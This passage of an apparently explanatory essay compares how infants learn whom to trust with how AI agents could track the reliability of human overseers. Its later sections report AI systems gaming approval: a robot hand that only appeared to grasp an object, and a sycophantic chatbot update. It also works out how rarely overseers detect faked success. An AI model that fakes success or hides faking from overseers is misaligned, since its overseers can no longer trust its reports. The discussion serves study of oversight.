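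The infants needed a lot of evidence to make this distinction. Each task began with three videos of the man's behaviour. For the half who did the copying tasks first, the difference was too small to rule out chance: 38% against 34% in the first experiment, and 43% against 27% in the second. The rest had already watched six extra videos before other tasks, and their figures were 67% against 15%, and 75% against 37%. In other experiments, infants readily copy adults they know nothing about, which suggests that they trust people by default and need repeated evidence to stop. But the extra videos mainly made infants copy the competent man more, and Zmyj and colleagues have no ready explanation for this.

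The man also looked confident when he was competent and unsure when he was not, so infants might have been responding to his manner. In *Sixteen-month-old infants are sensitive to competence in third-party observational learning*, Lee and Rutherford varied confidence and competence separately with 48 infants and found that competence mattered. The adult in Chow's study gave no signs of doubt either.

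Infants deferred to the competent man on some tasks but not others. In the other tasks, the man chose one of two new objects and caressed it, and infants then picked the same object about half the time, whether or not he had been competent. Zmyj and colleagues think the infants saw his choice as a matter of taste. Another possible explanation is that the videos of his competence had too little to do with choosing a toy.

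By 24 months, children trust people to varying degrees. In *24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* (2015), toddlers did not learn new words from someone who had named things wrongly. They learned better from someone who had only used objects in odd ways, but not as well as from an ordinary speaker.

### Anxious and depressed caregivers

An infant usually spends far more time with one or two caregivers than with anyone else, and has little to compare them with. In 2006, de Rosnay and colleagues tested how infants respond to an unwarranted warning from such a caregiver by training mothers to act anxiously towards a stranger. The infants, aged 12 to 14 months, showed more fear and avoidance of the stranger than when their mothers had behaved normally.

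Aktar and colleagues report that the link between a parent's anxious reactions and an infant's avoidance holds for infants who are fearful by temperament, whether or not the parent has an anxiety disorder. They also describe a longitudinal study by Murray and colleagues, in which fearful infants became more avoidant if a parent with an anxiety disorder had shown a lot of anxiety in front of them. This evidence is correlational, and genes that infants inherit from anxious parents could partly explain it. De Rosnay's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided how the mothers would behave, but it measured only the immediate effect. It is therefore plausible, though not established, that a parent's false alarms produce lasting fears.

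Research on depression has a similar gap. *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* (Aktar and Bögels, 2017) reviews experiments in which parents stopped responding to their 4-month-olds and kept a neutral face for a few minutes. The infants became stressed and showed less positive emotion. In correlational studies, infants aged 2 to 6 months were less positive and more flat or negative with a depressed parent than infants whose parents were not depressed. Two further studies found that infants of depressed mothers were more positive with a father who was not depressed. An infant's genes are the same with both parents, so the parent's behaviour probably contributes to the difference, though shared genes may too.

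Infants who see more negative emotion at home seem to pay less attention to it in other people's faces. Vaish and colleagues have suggested that this is because a frightened face stands out only if most faces an infant sees are happy. If so, a parent who often looks alarmed could make other people's warnings less noticeable.

Aktar and colleagues looked for such effects by measuring the pupils of 57 infants aged 14 to 17 months, because pupils widen with attention. The infants saw new objects alone, then next to emotional or neutral faces, then alone again. Fathers' depression predicted more attention to objects that had appeared with emotional faces. Mothers' depression predicted more attention in infants who were not prone to sadness and less in those who were. Neither parent's anxiety predicted attention. These results are tentative because the sample was small for the number of combinations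 examined. Pupil size also does not show whether an infant would avoid the object.

*Social cognition* points out that a look of fear may reveal something about the object or about the person, who might have a phobia. An infant who has seen only its mother's anxious reaction to one stranger cannot tell which. Seeing the father greet the same stranger warmly, or the mother react anxiously to everyone, would help. Evolution may limit what a mistaken signal can teach. Infant monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but do not learn to fear flowers that way.

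### Estimating an overseer's reliability

A machine can learn whom to trust by keeping score. Let $r$ be its estimate of how often an overseer is right. After each signal that it can check, it updates the estimate by

$$r\leftarrow r+\alpha\,(x-r),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the signal was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly trust changes. The learner then multiplies or divides its own odds of safety by $r/(1-r)$, which is 4 for an overseer who is right 80% of the time.

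Suppose a learner thinks there is a 60% chance that a slope is safe, goes if the chance exceeds 50%, and starts with $r$ at 0.8. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, two false alarms are enough to make it ignore the next warning.

| False alarms so far | Trust, $r$ | Chance of safety after a warning | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | Stays |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 | Stays |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.59 | Goes |

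With $\alpha$ at 0.05 it would take six false alarms. A low value makes the learner less likely to abandon a good overseer after an unlucky run, but slower to detect that an overseer has grown tired.

A learner who heeds a warning seldom finds out whether it was right. In this example, the learner needs other evidence to recognize a false alarm, such as seeing an older child walk down unharmed. The 14-month-olds had an easier task because they already knew where sunglasses go, so they could judge the man without taking any risk. Designers can also judge overseers safely by occasionally giving them cases with known answers, which is how Anthropic could tell that its testers were missing dangerous commands. This works only if the overseer is about as reliable on the test cases as on the new ones.

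A single score also hides the difference between an overseer who raises too many alarms and one who raises too few. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no danger})},$$

and calm changes them by the corresponding ratio for no alarm. The rates below are invented, apart from the reviewer's 14%, which is close to the figure for Anthropic's testers.

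| Overseer | Alarm when there is danger | Alarm when there is none | Effect of an alarm on the odds of danger | Effect of calm on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful parent | 90% | 10% | Multiplies by 9 | Divides by 9 |
| Anxious parent | 95% | 60% | Multiplies by 1.6 | Divides by 8 |
| Tired reviewer | 14% | 2% | Multiplies by 7 | Divides by 1.1 |

An anxious parent's alarm is weak evidence of danger, but if even this parent is calm, the stranger is probably harmless. With a tired reviewer, a refusal is a serious warning and an approval gives the agent almost no new information. Yet agents with permission prompts treat approval as the signal to go ahead. A learner should therefore track how reliable an overseer's alarms are separately from how reliable its calm is.

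### Slow, inconsistent and divided overseers

The simplest scoring rule fails when signals arrive late. Suppose an overseer spots every danger but always reacts two steps late, and a tenth of steps, scattered at random, are dangerous. An agent that matches each warning with its current step will find that only a tenth of the warnings are right, and will stop trusting an overseer who misses nothing. Li, Peng and Zhou blame slow reactions for the simulated car that learned not to move.

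Overseers are also inconsistent. TAMER's trainers gave less feedback as time went on, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands. An average over the whole session would overrate such an overseer's reliability at the end, when the agent most needs an accurate estimate. Even people who are trying hard make mistakes, like the contractors who fell off the edge of the arena in Rahtz and colleagues' study.

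When overseers disagree, a learner can weight each one's signal by how reliable that overseer is. Suppose a learner thinks a slope is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its mother, who is right 80% of the time, warns against the slope, which divides the odds of safety by 4. Its father, who is right 60% of the time, encourages it, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance of safety is then 27%, so the learner stays put.

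This method assumes that the overseers judge the slope independently. Suppose the father says nothing, and a grandmother who is also right 80% of the time joins in the mother's warning. The rule then divides the odds of safety by 16 and puts the chance of safety at 6%. But if the grandmother cried out only because she saw the mother's face, her warning adds no information, and the correct figure is 20%. Several copies of the same language model would be a poor panel of overseers because they tend to make the same mistakes.

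Some disagreements between overseers reflect different preferences rather than factual errors. In Pochampally's test, the three students who judged when an agent should ask for permission often differed, perhaps because people differ in how much they mind an interruption. A scoring rule that counts every departure from the majority as an error would treat the minority as unreliable. The infants who copied a competent man's use of a lamp, but not his taste in toys, may have been right to separate skill from preference. If each overseer is acceptable, an agent can also aim to do as well as the best of them, and Ebtekar and Cohen's proof with several mentors guarantees this in the long run.

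### Gaining approval without earning it

The overseer's errors discussed so far have been independent of the learner, but an agent rewarded for approval has a reason to cause errors. A child who wants praise for tidying a room can put the toys away or push them under the bed, and a parent looking in from the door will see a clean floor either way.

Machines have learned similar shortcuts. In 2017, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In 2025, Peng and colleagues' agent misbehaved to keep a human in control. The same year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.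 None of these systems needed a plan to deceive anyone, because training reinforced whatever earned the reward.

Penalizing an agent for faking success works poorly if overseers rarely notice. Suppose that an honest attempt earns 1 point of approval 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. Faking success earns 1 point unless the overseer notices, in which case the agent loses $L$ points. If overseers notice 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, $L$ has to exceed about 1.9 before honesty earns more on average. If they notice 5% of the time, $L$ has to exceed 7. A heavier penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide the faking well.

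Another approach is to change when the overseer's judgement applies. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains an idea that Abram Demski set out in 2018, building on work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that maximises a person's future approval may manipulate that person into approving. If the agent instead chooses plans that the person would approve of now, it has no such incentive, since most people would dislike a plan to manipulate them.

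Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to making AI safe, notes two obstacles. First, a person cannot inspect billions of plans expressed in a machine's own terms, so the agent needs a learned model of the person's judgement, and that model may be wrong just where it matters. Second, the model is limited to what the person understands. If the agent is working on a technology nobody has thought of, the person has no opinion about it. Letting an overseer judge results, as Frye and Feige did with their longer clips, eases the second problem but requires someone to carry out the plan first.

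### Approval Reward

People sometimes do what an absent person would want, even when they could get away with something else. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that an innate reward called Approval Reward explains this. Byrnes treats the brain as an RL system whose built-in reward function makes pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Approval Reward is another part of that function. It makes it pleasant when another person seems pleased and unpleasant when they seem displeased, and it is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other.

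The reward then generalises to situations where the other person is only imagined. Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex could win Hugh's approval by pretending to be honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes the plan itself unpleasant. The imagined overseer judges the plan before Alex acts, as in Demski's scheme. Alex may still go ahead if other motives are stronger.

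Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it obeys a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rule, and would break the rule when nobody could notice. The button responds to the robot's behaviour, whereas Approval Reward responds to thoughts.

Evidence from infants gives Byrnes's account mixed support. Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen reported in 2008 that when an adult who had been angered by an action could see them, 18-month-olds were reluctant to copy it, but they copied it more readily when the adult could not see them. Much of their restraint at that age depended on being in view, as it would for the robot with the button. Byrnes's account could fit this result if the imagined overseer develops later, but it does not predict when.

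The biology is uncertain too. Byrnes proposes that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, produce the reward, but nobody has identified them. A reader of Byrnes's *6 reasons why* objects that the concept is too broad, since Byrnes even uses it to explain saving up for a car. The reader asks what it predicts that other motives would not. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, an earlier post that describes the drive at length, another reader argues that it cannot explain why people began to punish rule-breakers, since punishing earns approval only once others expect it. Byrnes replies that the first punishments came from ordinary anger at people who got in the way, and that punishing later became a way to show others what one values.

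A simpler explanation for Alex's honesty is that Hugh would turn hostile if he learned the truth. Byrnes answers that some people keep to their principles when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when the people they care about most will despise them for it. That does happen, but it is hard to show that the cause is approval earlier in life, as Byrnes believes, rather than, say, habit or a moral conviction reached by reasoning.

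Several replies concern what would happen if engineers built such a reward into a machine. One reader describes replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. This is one person's report, but the same change might be easier for a machine that can edit itself. Another reader points out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and that an advanced AI might care as little about human approval, or seek the approval of other AIs instead.

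Byrnes shares many of these worries and does not claim to have a plan for safe AI. RL agents will lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models behave in some ways as if they had it, because they learn from human writing. Researchers disagree about whether that behaviour would survive further training, and Byrnes takes no side.

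An imagined overseer can also be wrong without anyone noticing. According to one reply to Byrnes's 2026 essay, nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. If a child backs away from a harmless dog because they imagine their parent looking frightened, the real parent can smile and stroke the dog to show it is safe. But the child will keep imagining the frightened look until they check with the real parent.
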